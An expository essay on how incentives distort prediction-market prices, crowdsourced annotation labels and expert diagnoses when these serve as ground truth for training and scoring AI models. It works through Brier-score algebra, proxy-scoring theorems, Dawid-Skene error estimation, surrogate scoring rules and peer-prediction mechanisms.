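# Prices, Crowd Labels and Expert Consensus as Ground Truth for AI: When Incentives Distort the Reference

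## What a reference signal is and how incentives shape it

A *reference signal* is whatever developers compare an AI system's answers with when they train or test it, whether or not it is correct. For arithmetic, they have the correct sum. For a forecast of an election three years away, the similarity of two news stories or the nature of a mole on a patient's back, they often have only other people's judgments, such as a market price, labels from paid workers or a specialist's diagnosis. *Ground truth* is the fact that the signal is meant to represent. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant a measurement made at ground level rather than an interpretation of data collected from far away (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff 2026, *Position*). In machine learning it now commonly means the dataset itself, which makes it easy to overlook the gap between the data and the facts.

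The people who produce reference signals work for rewards, and accuracy only sometimes earns them. For example, a contract on a prediction market, an exchange where people trade on whether events will happen, might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 6 cents, most readers take this *market price* to mean a 6% chance. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) similarly describes a price of 60 cents as commonly suggesting a 60% chance. Someone who buys at 6 cents gains 94 cents if the event happens and loses 6 cents if it doesn't, so buying is profitable on average whenever the true chance is above 6%. Traders seeking that profit push the price up, which indirectly links it to the true chance.

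A *label* is the answer that an annotator or expert attaches to an item in a dataset. In *CrossNews-UA* (Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser, 2025), annotators on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka judged whether two news articles matched in who, what, where and when. Three people labelled each pair, and the majority answer became the ground truth for testing a range of language models. A user of the benchmark takes the label to mean that the two stories do or do not match. Annotators earned $0.26 for an accepted pair, and $0.15 if the majority disagreed with them but their written comments followed the instructions, so $0.11 depended on agreeing with the majority. Working faster also raised hourly pay. At the average of nine minutes a pair, annotators earned about $1.72 an hour, compared with a Ukrainian minimum wage of $1.12, and someone who took half the time would have earned twice as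 much per hour.

Fear of lawsuits can also bias a doctor's diagnosis. Titus, Reisch and colleagues (2018), in *Malpractice Concerns, Defensive Medicine, and the Histopathology Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Lesions*, surveyed 207 US pathologists who read biopsies of pigmented skin lesions. Worry about malpractice suits pushed 57 of them (27.5%) toward a more severe diagnosis, by their own account, and only three toward a milder one. This direction is unsurprising, because a missed melanoma is the most common reason for a malpractice claim against a pathologist. Anyone who trains a model on such diagnoses treats them as a record of what the lesion is, even though the pathologist has a strong reason to avoid underdiagnosis in particular. The survey relies on self-report and does not measure how many diagnoses changed. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* (Müller, Hansen and Renzelmann,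 2025) defines defensive medicine as action that mainly serves to reduce legal liability, and includes the upgrading of benign lesions among its forms.

### Why evaluators use such signals, and for what

One reason to use prices as a reference is that *outcomes*, the record of what happened, arrive late. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that tests language models on questions about the future, includes questions that settle after seven days and others that settle after ten years, when the tested model will no longer be of interest. Old questions with known answers are quicker to score, but newer models may have seen the answers in their training data. Prices are available at once, and there are more of them every year. By the Congressional Research Service's count, US-registered exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and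 2020 and roughly 1,600 in 2025. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the usual argument for trusting prices, which is that traders bring their information to the market because they hope to profit from it.

Other questions have no answer that anyone could check. Annotators from different backgrounds may disagree about whether a sentence is positive or negative, and Högberg and colleagues stress that carelessness explains only some of this disagreement. Probabilities raise a similar difficulty. Levy (2025) uses the example of a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. The question "will I roll a 6?" has an outcome, 0 or 1, and a probability, 1/6. We know both for a die, but for an election we see only the outcome, and a market price is one way to approximate the probability.

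Developers use reference signals in three ways, and an error in the signal does different damage in each. The first use is as an *answer key*. ForecastBench scores a model on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the previous day's *crowd forecast*, the platform's aggregate of many people's forecasts, such as a market price. Once the question resolves, the benchmark uses the outcome instead. Karger and colleagues defend using the crowd forecast in the meantime because crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches. That seems right, but it helps least with questions years from resolution, which most need a temporary answer.

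A signal can also serve as a *baseline* that forecasters try to beat, with both scored against actual outcomes. On one set of ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports an error score of 0.096 for the market price alone, 0.109 for the best earlier language model and 0.075 for its own system (lower is better). The earlier model had the price in its prompt, so it would have scored better by repeating it. The price that a benchmark gives forecasters in the question is the *shown price*, and the score a forecaster would get by returning it unchanged is the *price-copying score*, here 0.096. An inaccurate price makes the baseline easier to beat, but it doesn't change how a given forecast is scored, because that depends on the outcome.

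The remaining use of the signal is as a *training target*, which shapes the model itself. Levy took the 512 most heavily traded yes/no questions on Polymarket, another prediction market, and rewarded small language models for answers close to the current price. One with 1.5 billion parameters outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. The comparison again measured distance from the market price, so it shows that the model learned to predict prices but leaves open whether it also got better at predicting events.

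### Brier scores, proper scoring rules and calibration

The usual measure of a yes/no forecast is the *Brier score*, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.06 scores 0.0036 if the event does not happen and 0.8836 if it does. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q. The expected score is

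p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is due to chance, which no report can remove. The second, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls the divergence, is the penalty for reporting anything other than p. With p = 0.06, an honest report has an expected score of 0.0564, and a report of 0.10 has one of 0.0580. Many reasonable-looking scores don't favor honest reports in this way. If the score were the absolute difference between f and o, reporting 0.06 would have an expected score of 0.1128 and reporting zero would have one of 0.06, so the forecaster would do better to report zero. Meteorologists were the first to use proper rules, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), and economists now use them to elicit people's beliefs.

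All of this assumes that o is the outcome. If a price m replaces o, the score becomes (q − m)², which is lowest at q = m whatever the forecaster believes about the event.

Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given probability p happen a share p of the time. Of 200 contracts trading at 6 cents, about 12 should pay out. If only 7 do, the rate is 3.5%, and the prices look too high. But calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly predicts whether it will rain each day. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0. *Calibeating* (2022) uses two forecasters with these scores to argue that calibration cannot identify experts.

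### How a price forms and how an annotation job runs

On Kalshi, the leading US prediction market, each trade pairs a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No, and together they put up the $1 that the winner collects. If one side pays 60 cents, the other pays 40 (Kalshi, *How are prices calculated?*). Traders either post an offer and wait (makers) or accept one already posted (takers). *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the figure came out, a taker could buy Yes at 32 cents or No at 72. The last trade had been at 28 cents, so Kalshi displayed 28%. A taker who put the chance anywhere between 28% and 32% had no profitable trade, and so no reason to move the price. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was on offer at 32 cents; beyond that, Yes cost 33 cents.

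Fees widen the gap. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues study, takers paid $0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. On 100 contracts at 6 cents, the fee is 40 cents on a $6 purchase, so the buyer profits on average only if the event's probability is above 6.4%. A business that would suffer from the event may also buy Yes as insurance and knowingly pay more than the odds justify.

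In an annotation job, a client, often a research team, writes guidelines, picks a platform and sets a price per item. For 21 years much of this work went through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which paid people "cents a task", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon shut it permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). On Prolific, where researchers recruit study participants, the client reviews each submission and can approve it, reject it or ask the participant to withdraw it. Approval triggers payment and is automatic after 21 days if nobody acts. According to Prolific's *Submissions guide*, a participant with too many rejections loses access to the platform, and the acceptance rate also affects who sees new studies. An annotator therefore has to consider the client's approval on every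 item, as well as the few cents it pays.

Clients usually have no answer key to check the labels against, because they are paying workers to produce one, so they check whether the workers agree. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), which presents a dataset about how long people stay in places, admitted only workers with approval rates above 95%, required at least five seconds per task and collected five labels for each task. When agreement in a batch fell below a set threshold, it discarded every label from the worker with the lowest estimated competence and measured agreement again, repeating this until the batch passed. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove a careful reader with an unusual view. Most projects settle the final label by majority vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023)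 examined 591 dataset papers and found only three datasets that reported a probabilistic method, which can give some annotators more weight than others.

### Three kinds of error

Majority voting works well against *random error*, which averages out over many items. For example, one annotator may misread a date in one article, and another may miss a name in the next. If three annotators each independently get 10% of yes/no items wrong, the majority gets only 2.8% wrong.

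*Systematic error* goes in the same direction for a recognisable kind of item. Bürgi and colleagues find that cheap contracts on Kalshi win less often than their prices imply, and give the illustration of contracts priced at 5 cents that win only 3% of the time. Adding people does not remove this error. Three pathologists who all fear the same lawsuit will agree with one another and still lean toward diagnosing melanoma.

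*Shared error* is error that the reference signal and the model under test have in common, so scoring hides it. If an event's true chance is 3% but its market price is 5 cents, a model that sees the price and answers 5% gets a perfect score against that price. ForecastBench leaves some room for this because it gives some models the crowd forecast and then, on unresolved questions, scores them against a later crowd forecast.

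Published error rates seldom separate the three. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 5.8% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and 23.9% in TACRED, a dataset for extracting relations from text. Randomly scattered mistakes would lower every good model's score by a similar amount and mostly preserve the ranking, but the same number concentrated on one kind of item would favour whichever model had learned to make the same mistakes.

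There are broadly three views of what to do with signals like these. The first is that a consensus among people with something at stake is the best reference available, whatever its faults. The second is that incentives distort the consensus, but the distortions are regular enough to measure and remove. The third is that a price, a label or a diagnosis measures something other than the truth, such as willingness to pay, agreement or legal caution, and that no correction will change this. The views differ on how large and stable the errors are, whether they change which models look best, whether a trained model inherits them, and whether waiting for outcomes would give a cleaner reference.

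## The view that an incentivised consensus is the best reference available

Defenders of market prices as a reference grant that a price can be wrong, but argue that every alternative is worse for an unresolved question. Levy considers prediction markets the most accurate source of calibrated probabilities now available, ahead of individual experts and polls, and therefore the best substitute for a probability that nobody can observe. This view rests partly on an argument about markets and partly on a less familiar one about outcomes, which are a noisy standard for judging forecasts.

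### Why a crowd with something to lose should be accurate

Useful information is scattered. A campaign volunteer, a pollster and a local reporter may each know something about an election that the other two don't. A market lets almost anyone take part and gives them a reason to act on what they know and to look for more. Someone with strong evidence has reason to stake more than someone with a hunch, so well-supported opinions should move the price further. Traders who are often wrong lose money, which leaves them less able to move the price later.

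Levy cites the *efficient market hypothesis*, the claim that prices already reflect the information available to traders, as the reason to trust prices. If contracts priced at 6 cents paid out only 3% of the time, anyone could profit by betting against them, and those bets would push the price down until the profit disappeared. But fees and the gap between buying and selling prices make small errors unprofitable to correct, so even in theory a price is accurate only to within the cost of trading on it.

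Supporters of markets favour them even for questions that have no obvious alternative measure. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) begins with a US Department of Defense plan for a market in geopolitical risk. Its contracts might have covered the growth of Egypt's non-oil output, or whether US forces would leave a given country within two years.

For crowds whose members submit probabilities instead of trading, part of the argument is simple algebra. If forecasters report g₁, g₂ and so on, with average ḡ, and the true probability is π, then

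(ḡ − π)² = average of (gᵢ − π)² − average of (gᵢ − ḡ)².

The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people forecast 30%, 50% and 70%, and the true value is 40%. Their squared errors average 0.037, while the crowd's average forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.01. Because variance is never negative, the average forecast's squared error can never exceed the members' average, however biased or ill-informed the members are.

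That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a crowd can beat its average member and still be far from the truth. To get close, the crowd needs members whose errors are at least partly independent. If 40 forecasters each typically miss by 10 percentage points, and their errors are unrelated, their average typically misses by 1.6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they all read the same news, the average typically misses by 4.7 points, and even an infinitely large crowd would miss by 4.5.

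Results from real markets give this theory some support. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small-stakes exchange run by professors at the University of Iowa, traders bought and sold contracts on each party's share of the vote in US presidential elections. Over the four elections from 1988 to 2000, prices in the final week missed the result by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the last Gallup poll. Even 150 days before the election, the average error was about 5 points. Four elections are a small sample, but a vote share can be compared directly with the price. A single election can't show whether the price of a contract on who will win was accurate, because if the contract trades at 60 cents and the candidate wins, the true chance may have been 60% or 95%.

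### An outcome is a single draw

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that the ideal label for a forecast would be a probability distribution, but we observe only one draw from it. In training on Levy's die, a model that correctly answers 1/6 never earns the maximum reward. When a six comes up, a model that was certain of it earns the maximum.

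To see how much this luck matters, Levy ran an experiment with known probabilities, training copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy trained on the correct answers. For another, Levy treated each answer as a percentage and replaced it with a random draw, so an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third copy only for putting its answers in the right format. The copy trained on correct answers got about 75% of problems right, and the format-only copy got about 67.5%. The copy trained on random draws averaged about 65% over repeated runs, so it learned nothing useful from the draws in 512 examples.

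This is good evidence that single outcomes can be a poor training signal, although Levy added a caveat in October 2026. Later research found that a step in the training algorithm harms calibration when outcomes are random, and Levy thinks this weakens the outcome-based results. The experiment also compares random draws with the exact probability, which no market supplies.

Other developers have acted on similar reasoning. *forecasting-tools*, a software package for building forecasting bots, tests them on open questions from Metaculus, a platform where people submit probabilities. It calculates the score a bot could expect if the community's forecast were the true probability, so a developer can compare two bots without waiting for the questions to resolve. The package selects yes/no questions that have at least 40 forecasters and will resolve within a year, and it recommends using at least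 100 questions. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) relies on the consensus only in part. Its training targets give the market's probability a weight of 30% when companies announce a deal and less as the deal nears completion.

### What each reference gains and loses

Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe training on prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in return for less variance. An outcome is authoritative but gives little information about which of a model's steps helped. Prices provide many intermediate targets, but these may reflect thin trading, herding or mistakes. The same trade-off applies to scoring, where it can be stated exactly with a little algebra.

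Suppose an event has true probability π and its contract trades at m = π + b, so that b is the error in the price. Two forecasters report a and c. If r is the reference, the first forecaster's Brier score minus the second's is

(a − r)² − (c − r)² = (a − c)(a + c − 2r).

A negative number means that the first forecaster did better. When the reference is the outcome, r is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so it equals π on average. The expected difference is then

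(a − c)(a + c − 2π) = (a − π)² − (c − π)².

This is exactly the difference between the forecasters' squared distances from the truth, so outcomes compare them without bias. On any one question, however, r lands on 0 or 1, which gives the difference a variance of 4(a − c)²π(1 − π). A price does not jump about in this way. With r = m, the difference is

(a − π)² − (c − π)² − 2b(a − c).

The final term replaces the coin-flip variance. This term favours whichever forecaster gave the higher probability if the price is too high, and the one who gave the lower probability if the price is too low.

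If an event has a true probability of 0.5 and two forecasters give it 0.5 and 0.6, the worse forecaster wins by 0.09 when the event happens and loses by 0.11 when it doesn't. The better forecaster's lead therefore averages 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over N independent questions like this one, the average lead has a standard error of 0.1/√N, so a lead of 0.01 reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, at about 384 questions. Even with that many questions, about half of all such tests would fall below the threshold by chance. For an 80% chance of passing it, the evaluator needs about 785 questions.

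If the price is exactly 50 cents, one question is enough to identify the better forecaster, who scores 0 while the worse one scores 0.01. If prices typically miss by 5 cents, equally often in either direction, about four questions are enough by the same calculation. This very large reduction in the number of questions needed explains much of the appeal of prices.

Real tests of forecasters have the same noise. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation from luck of less than δ/√N. This follows from the variance above, since π(1 − π) is never more than 1/4. If the forecasters typically differ by 0.1, a gap of more than 0.02 over 100 questions is hard to put down to luck. The article also describes a contest to forecast the 64 matches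 of a football World Cup, where the winning margin was 0.002.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after deliberating, using 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament and the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. When different models shared the same information, deliberation reduced their error by a statistically significant 0.020. When the information was split among them, the reduction was slightly larger, at 0.022, but it was not significant because the change varied about twice as much from question to question. An effect had to be at least 0.047 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it in that case. Even with more than 1,100 resolved questions, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, which scores models by outcomes, could not separate Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, whose average scores were about 0.004 apart.

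Someone choosing between two models can reasonably ignore a difference too small to show up in 1,100 questions, but doing so is less reasonable for a developer who makes dozens of small changes to one model and wants to keep those that help.

### When the price picks the wrong forecaster

For unlikely events, the same algebra can count against using prices as the reference. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.04 and its contract trades at 6 cents. One forecaster correctly says 0.04, and another says 0.06. Measured by squared error against the price, the correct forecaster scores 0.0004 and the other scores a perfect 0. This happens on every such question, so a longer test makes the wrong ranking look more certain instead of correcting it.

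The correct forecaster comes out ahead on average, but slowly. The expected lead is 0.0004 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.0078, so reaching the 95% threshold takes about 1,500 questions. About 60 of the 1,500 events would happen, compared with about 90 if the price were right, and the comparison depends on telling those two counts apart.

Scoring forecasters against a price ranks the wrong one first when the price is closer to the worse forecast. If the forecasts are 0.5 and 0.6 and the true probability is 0.5, the price has to be off by more than 5 cents for this to happen. With forecasts of 0.04 and 0.06, an error of more than 1 cent is enough. Prices therefore have to be more accurate to rank forecasters who nearly agree, as two good forecasters usually will on an event they both consider very unlikely.

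It is also possible to work out how many outcomes a flawed price is worth. Suppose every price in a test has the same error b. Prices then misstate the gap between two forecasters by 2b(a − c), ignoring the sign. With N independent outcomes, the typical misstatement is 2(a − c)√(π(1 − π)/N). The two are equal when

N = π(1 − π)/b².

The difference between the forecasters cancels out. At even odds, a price with an error of 2 cents estimates the gap as well as 625 outcomes do, and a price with an error of 5 cents does as well as 100. At a true probability of 0.04, a price with an error of 2 cents is equivalent to only 96 outcomes. Prices give an evaluator the better estimate until the number of resolved questions exceeds the equivalent number of outcomes. Related questions, such as 50 contracts on the same election, provide less information than the same number of independent questions, which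 shifts the balance toward prices. The size of b on real exchanges is an empirical question.

In practice, the error varies from question to question, so the comparison depends on the average of b(a − c) over the whole test. This average is zero if the price errors are unrelated to the differences between the forecasters and are as often too high as too low. Random errors usually meet this condition and require only a few extra questions. Systematic errors may not meet it. For example, if the market overprices unlikely events and one model gives them higher probabilities than its rival does, the price error repeatedly favours that model.

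### A theorem about substitutes for the outcome

Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove a general version of this condition. They consider a *proxy*, some other quantity that the evaluator can observe after the forecast. If the proxy and the outcome have the same expected value, given all the information available when the forecasters made their forecasts, then the expected difference between any two forecasters' scores is the same whichever one the evaluator uses. The ranking is therefore the same too, even if both forecasters are wrong. If the proxy also varies no more than the outcome does, given the same information, then using it makes the difference between the scores no more variable, and the comparison is at least as precise.

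The theorem covers scores for forecasts of an average, and a probability is the average of an outcome that can be 0 or 1. The theorem works because the formula for the Brier difference, (a − c)(a + c − 2r), contains r but not r², so only the average value of r affects the expected result. It does not extend to every kind of forecast. For quantiles, such as the level that a quantity will exceed one time in ten, Holzmann and Klar cite a proof that the proxy must match the outcome's entire distribution to preserve the comparison between flawed forecasts.

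Their own application is to volatility, the amount by which an asset's price fluctuates. The square of a day's price change is an unbiased but very noisy measure of that day's variance. The sum of the squared five-minute changes is also unbiased in their model and much less noisy. In a simulated example with 1,000 forecasts, they compared a forecaster who used the correct model with one who used a cruder model. The same forecasts produced a test statistic of 0.79 with the daily measure, well short of significance, and 3.98 with the five-minute measure, well past it. On real Bitcoin data, using hourly changes made little difference with squared error but helped considerably with another loss function.

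Holzmann and Klar don't discuss prediction markets, but a perfectly efficient market would satisfy both of their conditions. In such a market, next week's price would equal the event's probability given everything known next week. On average, that price would equal today's probability, because the rises and falls that unforeseen news might cause cancel out when weighted by their size and likelihood. The price also can't vary more than the outcome, which is always 0 or 1. An evaluator could then score today's forecasts against next week's price and get the same expected ranking as from the outcome, with less noise. The first view therefore follows mathematically if markets are efficient.

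The difficulty is that "all the information available" must include whatever the forecasters know. Suppose a contract on a court case trades at 40 cents. A model reads a filing that no trader has noticed and correctly raises its forecast to 80%. If the price stays at 40 cents, the model receives a penalty of 0.16, and a rival that copies the price receives none. The price's error is now closely related to the difference between the two forecasts, because the better forecaster found the error. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about training, that a model rewarded only for matching the market will have difficulty surpassing it.

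This problem already arises in practice. AIA Forecaster beat the market price on one set of ForecastBench questions, so it must have departed from that price in useful ways. Scoring it by its distance from the price would have penalised each of those departures.

A defender of prices can answer that the evaluator should wait a little. If traders read the court filing a week later and the price rises to 80 cents, scoring against the new price gives the model full credit, possibly years before the final ruling. That answer seems right to me when the market is merely slow.

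Scoring a model against a later price doesn't help with an error that lasts until the contract resolves. If traders keep overpaying for unlikely events, next week's price will also be too high, and a model that overestimates them too will still score better than one that doesn't.

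## The view that errors from incentives can be measured and removed

An evaluator who finds that contracts priced at 5 cents win only 3% of the time can still use the prices by reading 5 cents as 3%. People who hold the second view extend this reasoning to labels and expert judgments. The two repairs are correcting the signal afterwards and changing what its producers earn money for.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

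Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, took up the problem for patient records, which contain mistakes even though nobody has the true answers to compare them with. Their method estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew the true labels could count each annotator's errors, and anyone who knew the error rates could make a good guess at the true labels. The method starts from a rough guess and improves the two in turn, in the order that *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) sets out:

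1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the current guesses to estimate their error rates, and count how common each label is.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label on every item.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the numbers settle.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' theorem. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

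(share of items with label k) × (chance of the first annotator's answer if k is true) × (chance of the second's) × …

Suppose 20% of the skin lesions in a dataset are melanomas. Two cautious pathologists each diagnose melanoma in 95% of melanomas and 40% of benign lesions. A third diagnoses it in 90% of melanomas and 5% of benign lesions. On one lesion, the cautious pair say melanoma and the third says benign. The weight for melanoma is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.018, and the weight for benign is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.122, so the lesion has a 13% chance of being a melanoma. A majority vote would have labeled it a melanoma. On the next pass, it counts as 0.13 of a melanoma and 0.87 of a benign lesion. *Fast Dawid-Skene* saves time by assigning each lesion a single label on every pass.

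Counting the unknowns makes it plausible that agreement among annotators could reveal how often each is wrong. With two annotators and yes/no labels, there are five unknowns: the share of true yeses and two error rates per person. The frequencies of the four possible answer patterns give only three independent numbers. With a third annotator, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three annotators are enough if their answers carry some information and their errors are independent given the true label. Even then, the repeated passes used to estimate the error rates can stop at a solution that isn't the best fit.

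*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes both the original model and an extension called GLAD, which also accounts for the difficulty of each item. GLAD sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.1.

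When people don't behave as such a model assumes, the correction can do harm. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested a related method on 14 sets of human forecasts. It also treats the true answers as unknowns in a statistical model. They doubled the usual Brier score, so answering 50% to everything scored 0.5. The method was almost perfect on two datasets, scoring 0.000 and 0.037, but on four others it scored between 0.595 and 0.841, worse than answering 50% every time. A user who didn't know the outcomes would have had trouble telling whether their dataset was one where the method worked or one where it failed.

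### Splitting the error into parts

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow from survey research, where statisticians have long distinguished a respondent's answer from the true one. In their framework, a label depends on the true answer and on three sources of error: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and temporary conditions such as fatigue. The framework adds a fourth component, the annotator's own interpretation, for tasks where people can reasonably read the same item differently.

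Chew and colleagues tried this on 500 items from VariErr, a dataset in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled every item and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), followed by annotators (0.30) and labelling rounds (0.22). Ambiguity multiplied those odds by about nine, although they identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. They then counted an answer as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By that measure, the odds varied a great deal between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05).

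So the size of each component depends heavily on what the analyst treats as the truth. The split is still useful for choosing a repair, since clearer guidelines may help with ambiguous items, while Dawid-Skene suits annotators with different habits. It is less useful against a payment scheme that pushes everyone the same way, because that would shift the consensus itself, which serves as the correct answer in the first analysis. Certain pairs of annotators also tended to endorse each other's answers, and Chew and colleagues caution that these pairs may have shared an interpretation or merely a heuristic, such as relying on how many words the two sentences have in common.

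### Scoring against a label with known errors

Surrogate scoring rules leave the faulty labels alone and correct the score. Let e₁ be the chance that a label is 0 when the truth is 1, and e₀ the chance that it is 1 when the truth is 0. S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the scores that a forecast q would earn against each true answer. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give the forecast a score of

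[(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the label is 1, and

[(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the label is 0.

On average over the label's errors, this equals the score against the truth.

Suppose a pathologist labels 20% of benign lesions as melanoma and misses 5% of melanomas, so e₀ = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.05. A model gives a benign lesion a 10% chance of being melanoma. Its Brier score is 0.81 against a melanoma label and 0.01 against a benign one. The corrected score is (0.8 × 0.81 − 0.05 × 0.01)/0.75 = 0.863 if the pathologist says melanoma, and (0.95 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81)/0.75 = −0.203 if the pathologist says benign. Because the lesion is benign, the pathologist says melanoma 20% of the time and benign 80% of the time. The corrected score therefore averages 0.01, the same as the Brier score against the true label.

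Without the correction, the same model would average 0.17 on benign lesions. A rival that gives them a 20% chance would average 0.16 and score better, because 20% is closer to the rate at which the pathologist upgrades benign lesions. With the correction, the rival averages 0.04 and scores worse than the model.

The correction adds noise because dividing by 1 − e₀ − e₁ widens the gap between the two possible scores, from 0.80 to 1.07 in this example. If the error rates added up to 0.8, the correction would make the gap five times as wide. If they added up to 1, the label would carry no information about the truth, and the formula would require division by zero.

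The formula also assumes that error rates are the same for every item. Suppose the pathologist upgrades odd-looking benign moles far more often than plain ones. A single average rate then corrects too little for the odd-looking moles and too much for the plain ones, which favors a model that also upgrades odd-looking benign moles.

An evaluator rarely knows the error rates in advance. Liu and Chen estimate them from how often people agree. If P₁ is the true share of ones and P₀ the share of zeros, then:

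- the share of labels that are 1 is P₁(1 − e₁) + P₀e₀
- the share of pairs of labels that are both 1 is P₁(1 − e₁)² + P₀e₀²
- the share of triples that are all 1 is P₁(1 − e₁)³ + P₀e₀³

These three equations in three unknowns have a single solution if the evaluator also knows whether the true labels are mostly ones or mostly zeros. Without that fact, the evaluator can't distinguish honest annotators from annotators who reverse every answer in a world where the true labels are also reversed. Comparing four or more labels at a time adds no information. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the same kind of rule to forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate, estimating the error rates from all the participants' forecasts.

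The squares and cubes in those equations are correct only if people's errors are independent given the true answer. Dawid-Skene makes the same assumption when it multiplies probabilities.

### Paying for more than agreement

The other fix is to pay people differently. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check. The simplest is *output agreement*, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004 with a game where two players labelled the same image and scored if their labels matched. The extra $0.11 that CrossNews-UA paid for siding with the majority works similarly.

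In Lehmann's example, a player recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to write "lynx", because a partner is unlikely to know the species. Honest reporting is an *equilibrium* if nobody gains by departing from it while everyone else is honest. This holds only when people's own answers are also the ones they expect a partner to give, so such a scheme can collect common knowledge at best.

*Proper proxy scoring*, which Witkowski and co-authors proposed in 2017, uses a proper scoring rule to score each forecast against a combination of other people's forecasts. By Holzmann and Klar's theorem, the scores rank forecasters correctly if this proxy is right on average. According to Wang and colleagues, Witkowski and co-authors recommended using the average forecast pushed away from 50%, because plain averages tend to be too cautious.

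Under squared-error scoring, forecasters score best by reporting what they expect the proxy to be. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium if each forecaster, assuming the others are honest, expects the proxy to match their own belief on average. A forecaster who thinks the crowd knows more than they do may well expect this. But if they have read a court filing that the crowd missed, they will expect the proxy to differ from their belief, and will score better by reporting the crowd's likely forecast than their own.

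Some evidence for this family of schemes is encouraging. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and co-authors (2025) found that proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did, compared with simply asking people. In a 2021 trial that Karger and others ran with 1,284 people from Prolific, participants whose pay depended on predicting the forecasts of a separate expert team were more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. But the experts' own rewards depended on outcomes, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a crowd is scored only against itself.

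*Peer prediction* is the wider family of methods that reward people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Several versions pay for a statistical link between reports instead of a bare match. Correlated agreement compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how much each uses each label. Two people who always answer "no match" would agree every time by chance, so they earn nothing. The peer truth serum instead divides the reward for a match by the answer's frequency. If 10% of reports are "melanoma" and 90% are "benign", a match on "melanoma" pays nine times as much as a match on "benign".

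Honest reporting is an equilibrium under these schemes if people's observations are related only through the truth. But there are also dishonest equilibria, and Liu and Chen cite experiments in which participants reached them more often than the honest one. Their own mechanism uses the surrogate rule to score each person against a randomly chosen peer. With enough people and tasks, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do, if each person treats all their tasks the same way.

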